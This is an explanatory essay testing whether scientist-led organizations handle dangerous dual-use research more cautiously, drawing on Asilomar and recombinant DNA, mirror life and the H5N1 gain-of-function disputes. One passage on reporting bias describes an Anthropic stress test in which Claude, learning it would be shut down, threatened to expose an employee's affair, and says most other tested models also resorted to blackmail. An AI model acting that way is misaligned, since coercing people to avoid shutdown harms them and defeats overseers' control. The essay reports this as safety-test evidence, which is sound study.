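# Are scientist-led research organizations more cautious with dangerous dual-use work?

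## The claim and how to test it

Some leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies hold that organizations run by scientists handle dangerous technology more responsibly than those run by entrepreneurs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, argued this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The claim can also be checked against the record of biologists and physicists, who have worked for decades on things that could kill a great many people, under both their own rules and rules set by others.

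A *Wall Street Journal* interviewer asked Amodei how scientists who lead AI companies differ from technology entrepreneurs. In the transcript that Chiang published in *Read With Me*, Amodei pointed to a "long tradition of scientists thinking about the effects of the technology they build" and of "not ducking responsibility". He said scientists primarily want to create something for the world, so they worry when it might go wrong. He said entrepreneurs of the social media generation had other motives and came up through different "selection effects", the filtering that decides who rises in a field. He counted himself and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the scientists.

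Taken literally, Amodei's claim is about attitudes, which is the word he used. Several more steps connect a leader's attitude to what happens in a laboratory. The claim is also easy to confuse with a different point he made shortly before the interview, when he shared a stage with Hassabis. In the transcript that Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315*, he said that researchers lead both his company and Hassabis's, "or the research part of the companies", and that companies of that kind will succeed. Hassabis agreed. Their forecast is about success rather than caution, since a reckless company can also succeed.

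Amodei benefits from this claim, so although it may be true, it needs better support than his word. *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, an article in the newsletter Sources, reports that the big AI labs spent that week attacking one another and that OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, called Amodei's comments "elitist" and "undemocratic". Lehane explained that his complaint was mostly about companies that sell to businesses and neglect the wider public.

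The Davos argument is in tension with what Amodei told *60 Minutes* two months earlier, that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the big decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes more of the exchange, in which the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

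Amodei has continued to make this point. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists, in order of severity, those he fears might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power, and puts AI companies fourth. He makes no exception for companies led by scientists, and he adds that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task". In September, in a clip posted by Rupar (2026), he called it "very strange that this technology is being built by a private company" and said that government and the public need a stake. In November he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

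The two positions are compatible, because one compares scientists with entrepreneurs and the other concerns whether anyone leading these companies is good enough. A person can think scientists are more careful than entrepreneurs and still want limits on them. A remark Amodei made on a podcast the following month is harder to reconcile with the Davos argument. He said there is "a certain randomness" to how a few people end up leading these companies, according to Fortune (2026). If chance put them there, selection effects explain less about them. He could reply that their professions had already shaped them before chance picked them, which seems fair. The argument then depends on the culture of science, which has been tested in other fields for much longer than in AI.

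### Three meanings of "scientist-led"

People use "scientist-led" to describe quite different arrangements. Most plainly, it means that the leader trained as a scientist. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Dario Amodei*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, trained as a neuroscientist, according to a guest on the World Economic Forum's podcast. Both then spent years doing AI research, so both count as scientists. But Google owns Google DeepMind, and having a scientist in charge of the laboratory does not determine what Google does with its models. Researchers at a scientist-led organization may also doubt that it can do the work safely. PBS reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 after concluding that no company can.

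Self-governance differs from leadership by scientists because the researchers make and enforce the rules for their own work, whoever employs them. When molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for gene-splicing experiments, it made no difference whether scientists ran the institutions where they worked.

"Scientist-led" may also mean that researchers hold safety authority inside an organization, so they can see the facts about a risk, stop or delay the work, and make that decision binding. Researchers can have this authority where no scientist is in charge. For example, a committee of biologists can refuse to let an experiment start at a university whose president is an economist. Researchers can also lose it where scientists run nearly everything else. In July 2026 the US government adopted a policy that adds independent, top-down assessments for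 certain risky projects, according to *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. A scientist still heads the laboratory but no longer makes the final decision on whether such a project goes ahead with federal money.

Amodei was talking about leaders' training. Much of the historical evidence concerns self-governance and safety authority, so successes and failures there are only indirect evidence for or against his claim.

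### Caution, and some laboratory vocabulary

Nearly everyone who handles dangerous things says they take the danger seriously, so a fair test has to look at conduct. A workable definition of caution covers four kinds of conduct that an outsider can find evidence of: giving up or delaying risky work, containing it, reporting failures, and accepting an outside check. Delay sometimes takes the form of a moratorium, an agreed or ordered pause on a whole kind of research. An organization can be cautious in some of these ways and not others. A laboratory with excellent air filters may not report a needle-stick injury, and a team that reports every spill may fight any reviewer with the power to stop its project.

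Most of the record comes from dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but has results or materials that could also cause serious harm. For example, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that the capabilities that would let a model help make a biological weapon are usually the ones that would let it help make vaccines. People who drop dangerous work out of caution therefore generally give up a benefit too.

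The fiercest dual-use disputes in biology concern gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread. *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern* (Kelle and Dando, 2026) traces worries about the misuse of modern biotechnology to the early 1970s, when researchers began making recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources.

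The principal investigator is the scientist who heads a research group and answers for its project. That person usually won the grant and will put their name on the papers, so whoever is best placed to notice a hazard also has the most to lose by stopping the work. Biosafety levels grade a laboratory's containment from 1 to 4. At level 1, people work on an open bench with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, where they handle Ebola virus, they wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets. An institutional biosafety committee reviews the hazardous biological work at its own institution. Most of its members are typically colleagues of the people they review, and a few are outsiders, so the committee is partly self-governance and partly an outside check.

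Government rules also affect how carefully an organization works, and they vary by funding source and over time. Some US policies on hazardous biology bind only federally funded research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains, so a privately funded company can escape a requirement that a university has to meet. The policy of July 2026 replaced one from 2024 and bars federal money for gain-of-function work that meets its definition of dangerous, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published by ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. Regulators now start from the possible consequences of the research rather than from a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) describes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A university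 laboratory may therefore look more careful than a company, or more careful than it did ten years earlier, because of the law it works under rather than the character of its people.

### The argument in five premises

Amodei offered a few sentences in an interview and never set out a full argument. Spelled out so that each step can fail on its own, it would go roughly like this:

1. Scientists see dangers sooner than other people do.
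2. Having seen a danger, they will give up work that would have rewarded them.
3. Their caution holds when rivals press ahead and funders want results.
4. It reaches daily practice, down to the student or technician at the bench.
5. Organizations led by others do worse on the same tests.

Scientists plausibly see dangers sooner, because the people who invent a technique are the first to know what it can do. But they may still misjudge how likely it is to go wrong, and people who handle a hazard every day may stop seeing it as dangerous.

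The motives Amodei describes can make scientists either more or less willing to give up rewarding work. A researcher who wants to create something for the world will worry about harming it. But the same researcher may believe that the project will cure cancer, which makes stopping look irresponsible. Scientists also work for rewards other than money. Being first matters a lot, and if a scientist pauses, somebody else may publish first.

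Amodei himself has raised the main worry about the premise on rivals and funders. According to Gee's transcript of the Davos panel, he said he would prefer a slower timeline but that slowing down is not possible "because we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". Rogelberg reports that on a podcast in February 2026 he spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", while maintaining that Anthropic does more on safety than other companies. If such pressure sets the pace of development, who leads the organization may not matter much.

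Daily practice is easy to forget because leaders give the interviews. Even if a director is sincerely worried about a pathogen, a tired doctoral student can still prop open a lab door.

If the fifth premise is true and organizations led by others do worse, that alone would make scientists the safer choice, even if they are often careless. But good data for that comparison are scarce, so the argument has to rely more on the first four premises. Those premises also supply a mechanism. Without a mechanism, a difference between two kinds of germ laboratory gives little reason to expect the same difference between two kinds of AI company. Doubts about the premises also compound. Someone who gives the first premise an 80% chance, and each of the next three an 80% chance if the ones before it are true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

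The comparison also requires the organizations to be similar in other ways, and in the same Davos interview Amodei named a difference, which is that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. According to Chiang's transcript, he said that it is hard to fight your own business incentives and easier to choose a business model in which you need to fight them less. He may well be right, but this means that any good behaviour at Anthropic could be explained by its customers rather than by its chief executive's doctorate. There are too few leading AI companies to separate the two explanations statistically.

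### Three traps in the evidence

Scientist-led organizations, such as universities and government laboratories, do more of the dangerous work than companies run by software entrepreneurs, so a raw count of accidents will make them look worse. Suppose a university has 1,000 people working with dangerous pathogens and records ten accidents in a year, while a company has 50 such people and records one. The university has ten times as many accidents but half the rate, with one accident per 100 workers rather than two. Calculating these rates requires knowing how many people did hazardous work, for how long and with what materials, and laboratories often don't publish that.

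Reporting distorts the picture in a different way, because only disclosed failures can be counted. Suppose one laboratory has ten accidents and reports nine, while another has thirty and reports six. The first is more honest and has a third as many accidents, but its reported total is 50% higher. The same problem occurs in AI. In one of Anthropic's stress tests, Claude ran an email account at a fictional company, discovered that it was about to be shut down, and threatened to expose an employee's affair. Anthropic published the result, and people came to associate the behavior with Claude. CBS News reported that, according to Anthropic, almost all the popular models it tested from other firms also resorted to blackmail.

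Disclosure shouldn't automatically count as caution, because it can also benefit the organization that discloses. When Anthropic announced that it had stopped a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those raising the alarm of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit them and shut out competitors. Rogelberg also records the charge that Anthropic's warnings are "safety theater", which Amodei denies. The definition of caution should still include whether an organization reports its failures. But a long list of accidents can be evidence of both good reporting and bad containment, and only an independent way of finding accidents, such as an inspection, can distinguish the two.

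The famous cases are not a representative sample. Amodei's "long tradition" consists of episodes people remember because something dramatic happened, such as scientists calling a halt, building the bomb or letting a virus out. Asilomar is well known because the biologists there had paused their work. A group that noticed a similar hazard and quietly carried on would probably be forgotten, and so would a student who thought of a dangerous experiment and decided never to run it. Since cases of both restraint and its absence are missing, it isn't clear which way the record is biased. A single case can show that restraint is possible, or that scientists can't always be relied on for it, but not how often they exercise it.

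## Do scientists see the danger first? Recombinant DNA and mirror life

Recombinant DNA is the best-known case of scientists raising an alarm about their own field before any regulator had noticed a problem. It supports the premise that scientists see dangers sooner than other people. But the person who saw the danger was not the one planning the experiment, and the scientists who then took charge of the problem set a large part of it aside.

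### From a telephone call to a worldwide pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His doctoral student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40 genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put the result into *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied, making those genes much easier to study. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, and her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object.

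Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued its rules for this research, reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack told Berg to use something that doesn't grow in "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg later told Discover magazine that he was "at first annoyed and told him to go to hell". According to Time's *Doomsday*, he knew that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and that early batches of polio vaccine had contained it without apparent harm. But after talking to colleagues he decided he couldn't be sure the experiment was safe, and that winter he suspended the work.

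Mertz had already given up the experiment. According to Doogab Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), she had not seriously considered the risk until Pollack raised it. So Pollack, who taught her while she was visiting, immediately saw a public hazard that the two people who knew the experiment best had missed.

Fredrickson's history suggests this was because many molecular biologists knew a great deal about DNA but had only rudimentary training in handling germs. They kept viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a plug of cotton in between. Yi writes that when Berg later had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, all of them showed signs of exposure, although nobody reported being ill. Contaminated polio vaccine may account for some of that exposure.

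Berg organized a first meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. He told the participants that anything less than a serious effort to define the risks was "to play Russian roulette". Francis Black of Yale acknowledged the risk and was willing to take it. Even if five or ten people died, he said, that "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save.

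That June, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an experiment he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. They had joined two plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics and grown the hybrid in *E. coli*. The method was simple, and some listeners realized that others could soon use it on more worrying genes. They took their concerns to the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel, and the academy asked Berg for help.

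The result was the "Berg letter" of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading. One was giving antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins to bacteria that didn't already have it. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile experiments.

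Yi notes that Cohen and Boyer also signed, although the pause covered work very close to their own. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that scientists everywhere observed it.

A few scientists saw the danger of recombinant DNA and spoke up, but most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, as the historian Matthew Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told a friend privately that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, but he said nothing about the subject in public at the time.

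### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They concluded in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of risk (minimal, low, moderate and high) and two kinds of containment. Physical containment uses procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets, filters and airlocks, to keep organisms in. Biological containment uses bacteria and plasmids that can't survive or spread outside the laboratory.

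Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature, for example, required only minimal precautions. DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals generally required a low-risk facility and the safest bacterial host available. DNA from mammals and birds was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so it required a moderate-risk facility and a host proven unable to thrive outside the lab. The participants wanted to postpone some experiments altogether, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes.

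NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's history explains the two scales:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding fine airborne droplets |
| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in rather than out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out |
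| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

Each type of experiment got a P level and an EK level. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so even if only one in 100 million survived, a spilled litre of an EK2 strain could leave about 10,000 alive. That helps explain why the Asilomar participants thought large-scale work was riskier. They wanted nobody to grow more than 10 litres of recombinant bacteria that could make harmful products.

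Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA research. The field governed itself through guidelines that researchers had largely worked out. Some researchers broke the rules, but NIH funded most of the research and could withhold money from people who ignored them.

They also admitted in the Asilomar statement that molecular biologists don't generally study how bacteria survive in the wild, and that they would need help from people who do.

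The guidelines have lasted for half a century, with amendments. In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace them and invited comments until October 19. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biohazards in laboratory research, including natural pathogens and toxins, and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, even projects funded by someone else. The existing guidelines cover engineered genetic material, which worried molecular biologists in 1974. Natural pathogens can be far more dangerous than engineered ones, but those biologists had just invented a technique and perhaps inevitably focused on it.

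### What the organizers left off the agenda

The organizers of the 1975 meeting also saw that recombinant DNA could be used for biological warfare, but they decided not to discuss it. David Baltimore, speaking for them at the start, called it "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. Just before the conference, a working group on plasmids had written that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard and that a treaty should prohibit it. The organizers kept this out of their draft. When participants asked why, Baltimore said that a number of people regarded it as a philosophical matter of free inquiry. According to Cobb, Berg then proposed a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment available at the time, and participants adopted it with few dissenters.

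Ethics and public consent got little more attention. Before the meeting, a man in Wisconsin named Kenneth Quade wrote to remind Berg that scientists themselves had been urging the public to discuss the moral and political side of genetic engineering, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates in Germany and the United States. The activist group Science for the People sent the conference a document, which Sydney Brenner, one of the organizers, later said most people "just read and threw away". Mertz had disagreed with her seniors since before the first Asilomar meeting. She thought society, rather than scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit.

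According to an encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference*, which draws on the historian Susan Wright, the narrow agenda helped make the case for letting scientists govern themselves, because only they could solve a purely technical problem. Wright puts it more strongly in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, saying that the conference was designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, so it was essential to exclude the most fundamental questions. (Wright is a member of Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of risky research.) Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that participants accepted reform because they expected harsher federal rules if they didn't.

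Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Berg was horrified when he found out a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the news had spread, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

Still, the narrow agenda may have helped the 1975 meeting, where a quarrelsome group agreed in four days on rules that laboratories could use. In February 2025, 300 people, including activists, artists and social scientists, gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. Their programme was far broader, and they produced 27 separate documents, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those present. The 1975 organizers might well have ended with no rules at all if they had also tried to settle weapons, ethics and commerce that week. That is a good reason to leave those questions out of a single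 meeting, but a weaker one for not having anyone else deal with them.

### What outsiders added in Cambridge

In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which is also home to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. He called a public hearing for June 23. In MIT's recording of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he asks Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", apparently meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

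This could have become a witch hunt. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. It also asked for a citizens' review board. The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), told the council that some people wanted a board of proponents and opponents. The final board had nine members, including several who worked in public health but no research scientists.

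The board members took the job seriously. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 they concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Matthew Meselson and George Wald, prominent Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told the Crimson that the board had impressed them. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, but it failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The council then made nearly all the board's recommendations law, and even Vellucci voted for them.

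The board found no catastrophic risk that the biologists had missed, but it made the rules firmer and gave more people a say in them. The Cambridge City Council's ordinance turned the NIH guidelines, until then a condition of federal grants, into local law. The National Library of Medicine notes that the ordinance also went beyond the guidelines by requiring specific safety training and a place for laboratory technicians on the committees that review the work. Technicians handle the cultures and would probably be among the first to fall ill. The Asilomar statement had called for laboratories to warn them of the hazards, train them and monitor their health, but it did not propose giving them a say in reviewing the work. After 100 hours of work, the nine laypeople on the board came close to the experts' own conclusion, which suggests that laypeople can do more than panic about technical risks.

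Like the experts, they also overlooked deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was then starting out in this research, told the Crimson that people "completely ignored" it and that almost all the discussion was about accidents.

### The same discovery in Moscow

By then the Soviet Union had been working on deliberate misuse for several years. In the late 1960s its generals had nuclear weapons and were losing interest in biological ones. A prominent biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, helped change their minds. According to Amy Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), he wrote an influential paper on the need to use the latest biotechnology to develop weapons. In 1971, the year Pollack telephoned Berg, the Soviet leadership issued a secret decree that began a modern weapons programme.

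Scientists had a formal role in the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet government joined the treaty that bans these weapons. That same year it secretly created a council under the Soviet Academy of Sciences to advise on and supervise all work on them. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, to carry out the council's decisions. The programme eventually employed about 65,000 people. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme and attended the safety discussions as friendly colleagues.

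Most Soviet biologists had far less choice than Berg. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 scientists from the programme, describes recruits who learned only in stages what their research was for, and objectors who had nowhere to turn and feared extreme consequences if they quit. It is therefore unfair to compare their restraint with that of Americans who risked little more than a lost publication. Ovchinnikov is different because he urged the work himself. He saw what the new genetics could do at least as early as anyone at Asilomar, and he saw it as an opportunity, which shows that understanding a technology early is just as useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

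### Were the fears exaggerated?

The accident that people feared in 1974 didn't happen. According to the National Library of Medicine, researchers had enough experience within a few years to judge the dangers minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules. Engineered microbes now make most of the world's insulin. Containment may have prevented some trouble early on, but the technique later spread so widely under much lighter rules that the original risk of ordinary experiments must have been small. This is weaker evidence about the experiments the Asilomar participants wanted to put off entirely, such as those with dangerous pathogens.

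The sceptics turned out to be largely right. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, said in August 1974 that his own laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into a bacterium was "entirely harmless". James Watson had signed the Berg letter, but by the time of the Asilomar conference he wanted to drop the restrictions, and he heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. The organizers agreed that the risks were unknown, but the Asilomar statement gives that as the reason for caution, while Watson concluded that everyone should get on with their experiments.

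The organizers had the stronger argument, even though the outcome favored Watson. They faced an unknown chance of an epidemic, and guarding against it delayed some experiments by about seven months and led to rules that they expected to loosen. They acknowledged in their statement that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected. Given that uncertainty, a short delay was reasonable whether or not the danger was real.

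But the premise is about foresight, and the scientists' foresight was worse than their caution. They predicted an accidental epidemic, which never came, and set aside the question of weapons while a superpower was building them. Berg later seems to have had mixed feelings. According to the National Library of Medicine, he suggested that the early caution had helped recombinant DNA succeed, but Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with him unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking up.

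### Mirror life

Mirror life, the more recent case, is a danger that doesn't exist yet. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by their molecular shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

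In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to create them, and on funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They thought scientists were at least a decade away from being able to make one. The group included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists as well as people who build synthetic cells. One of the cell builders, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed direction after studying the risks.

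Mirror life was one of the main subjects at the Asilomar anniversary two months later, and further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Adamala says the scientists of 1975 were talking about combining properties of different organisms, which is very different from engineering something that "doesn't exist in nature from scratch". That difference makes it easier to either overestimate or underestimate the risk of mirror life. Scientists in 1975 could reason from bacteria and viruses they already knew, and they still overestimated the risk.

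Scientists disagree mostly about where to stop. At Asilomar in 2025 they debated whether to ban the research or find a responsible way to do it, and who should decide. Mirror molecules on their own can't reproduce, and they are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that research on such molecules should be kept distinct from mirror life, and that fear of the organisms is a poor reason to stop it. His objection is serious, because a ban that started at too early a step in the research would give up likely medicines to avoid an organism that nobody can make. But the line is hard to draw, since some of the tools that would help chemists make large mirror molecules would also bring a mirror cell closer.

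The US government drew one in July 2026. The policy that ASPR published bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, because its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research lists this among the ways of making a biological agent more harmful. Purely computational research is generally still allowed. Stopping privately funded work would take further action, which an interagency group is to explore under the policy. The funding ban came 19 months after the public warning, whereas five years passed between Pollack's telephone call and the first NIH guidelines.

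One reason it went so fast is that scientists had little to give up. Nobody had made a mirror organism, let alone sold one, and hardly anyone had built a career on the idea. Adamala made a real sacrifice by abandoning a line of research, but she could still build ordinary synthetic cells. With recombinant DNA in the 1970s, scientists had more to lose much sooner. Berg suspended his experiments, which left an opening for Cohen and Boyer. They were the first to clone genes and got the patents, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to make money from the technique. Cobb concludes that people should argue about a technology before large financial interests form around it. Mirror life is good evidence that scientists can spot a danger early, but because they had little to give up, it is poor evidence that they will make sacrifices to avoid one.

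### How far the first premise holds

Scientists raised the alarm about both recombinant DNA and mirror life before any politician or journalist could point to a specific hazard. That is good evidence for the premise, even though people tend to forget the cases where scientists said nothing. The 80% used earlier as an illustration looks about right for the claim that *some* scientist will notice a danger first.

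That isn't enough to support Amodei's argument, because he was talking about the scientists in charge. Berg was in charge, and he dismissed the warning. His training let him follow Pollack's objection and gave him a circle of colleagues who knew enough to tell him it might be right. An entrepreneur with good scientific advisers could have that too, but would have to take more of it on trust. Half of the mirror life story is also about people from neighbouring fields telling the builders something they hadn't known. The odds that the head of a laboratory will be the first to see its dangers are probably closer to even, and they seem lower for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Having a scientist in charge helps most here when other scientists with no stake in the project can call them to raise objections.

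## Will scientists give up rewarding work? Gain-of-function research

Unlike the scientists who warned about mirror life, who had little to lose by stopping, virologists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them depend on that work for their grants, laboratories and reputations. In 2011 two of them finished experiments that alarmed many other scientists. The argument that followed is probably the best test of the second premise, that scientists will give up rewarding work when they see a danger in it.

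### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led separate groups that wanted to know whether it could start spreading through the air between mammals, and what the warning signs would be. Health officials could then look for those signs in birds and start work on vaccines early.

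Both groups found that it could. Fouchier told a flu conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked and that this was "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Although he plainly saw the danger, he had sent a paper with the full details to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*.

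NIH had funded both studies. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board wanted the researchers to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members thought the possible benefits, such as better vaccines and better monitoring of birds, did not justify the risk of helping someone make a weapon. At first they worried less about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

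The board did want people with a legitimate need, such as vaccine researchers, to get the full details, but this proved difficult. In February 2012, at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board met on March 29 and 30, voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

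People involved gave different reasons for the reversal. Kawaoka thought the board had come to understand the work's value for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that Fouchier's new version also made it clearer that the airborne virus had not killed the laboratory animals that caught it. But Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the members "found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for passing on the missing details and no agency was willing to run one.

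Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted no. He thought the revised papers would still let others repeat the work immediately, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. He also feared a leak, because he believed that a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 after a 20-year absence had escaped from a Russian laboratory.

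*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. He first said he would publish without one, but then applied for one and got it.

If Berns was right, an outside check failed partly because nobody had set up an office to handle confidential details. The board also first saw the papers after the viruses had been made, when it could only influence who read about them. Anyone who wanted to stop or change the experiments would have had to act when NIH was deciding whether to fund them, and US policy later put the review at that stage.

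### A year without experiments

In January 2012, while the board's first recommendation still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium. They would not do any research that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or any experiments with the live viruses they had already made transmissible. In the same announcement, they defended the research as safe and important. They wrote that the pause would give people time to work out how to handle both the promise and the problems of the research, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

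The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. After about ten months, three of the leading flu researchers called for the work to resume because the conditions for it "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". In January 2013 the original 39 and one more colleague declared the moratorium over. They said laboratories should still wait if they were in a country that had not yet settled its rules, which included the United States, or if they were elsewhere but used US funding.

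Losing a year is a real sacrifice in a competitive field, and no law forced the researchers to make it. They also told some of their own group to wait longer. By the definition of caution used here, that counts as delaying risky work and, to some extent, as accepting an outside check.

The flu researchers gave up less than Paul Berg did in 1971, when he suspended an experiment he had not yet done. They had already finished their experiments, and the papers that made them famous came out during the pause. They stopped after a public outcry, and said they were stopping because of the debate rather than because they thought the work was too dangerous. They also chose what the moratorium covered and when it ended, and Fouchier and Kawaoka both went back to their research afterward. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists will accept a delay to calm the public, but it doesn't show that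 they will drop a line of research.

### Scientists against scientists

The field split openly in July 2014, after a run of accidents at US government laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of researchers who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, meaning germs that could both spread widely and make people very ill. They wanted the halt to last until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, and a comparison with safer ways of learning the same things. Within weeks another group, Scientists for Science, whose supporters included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. Many scientists signed each statement.

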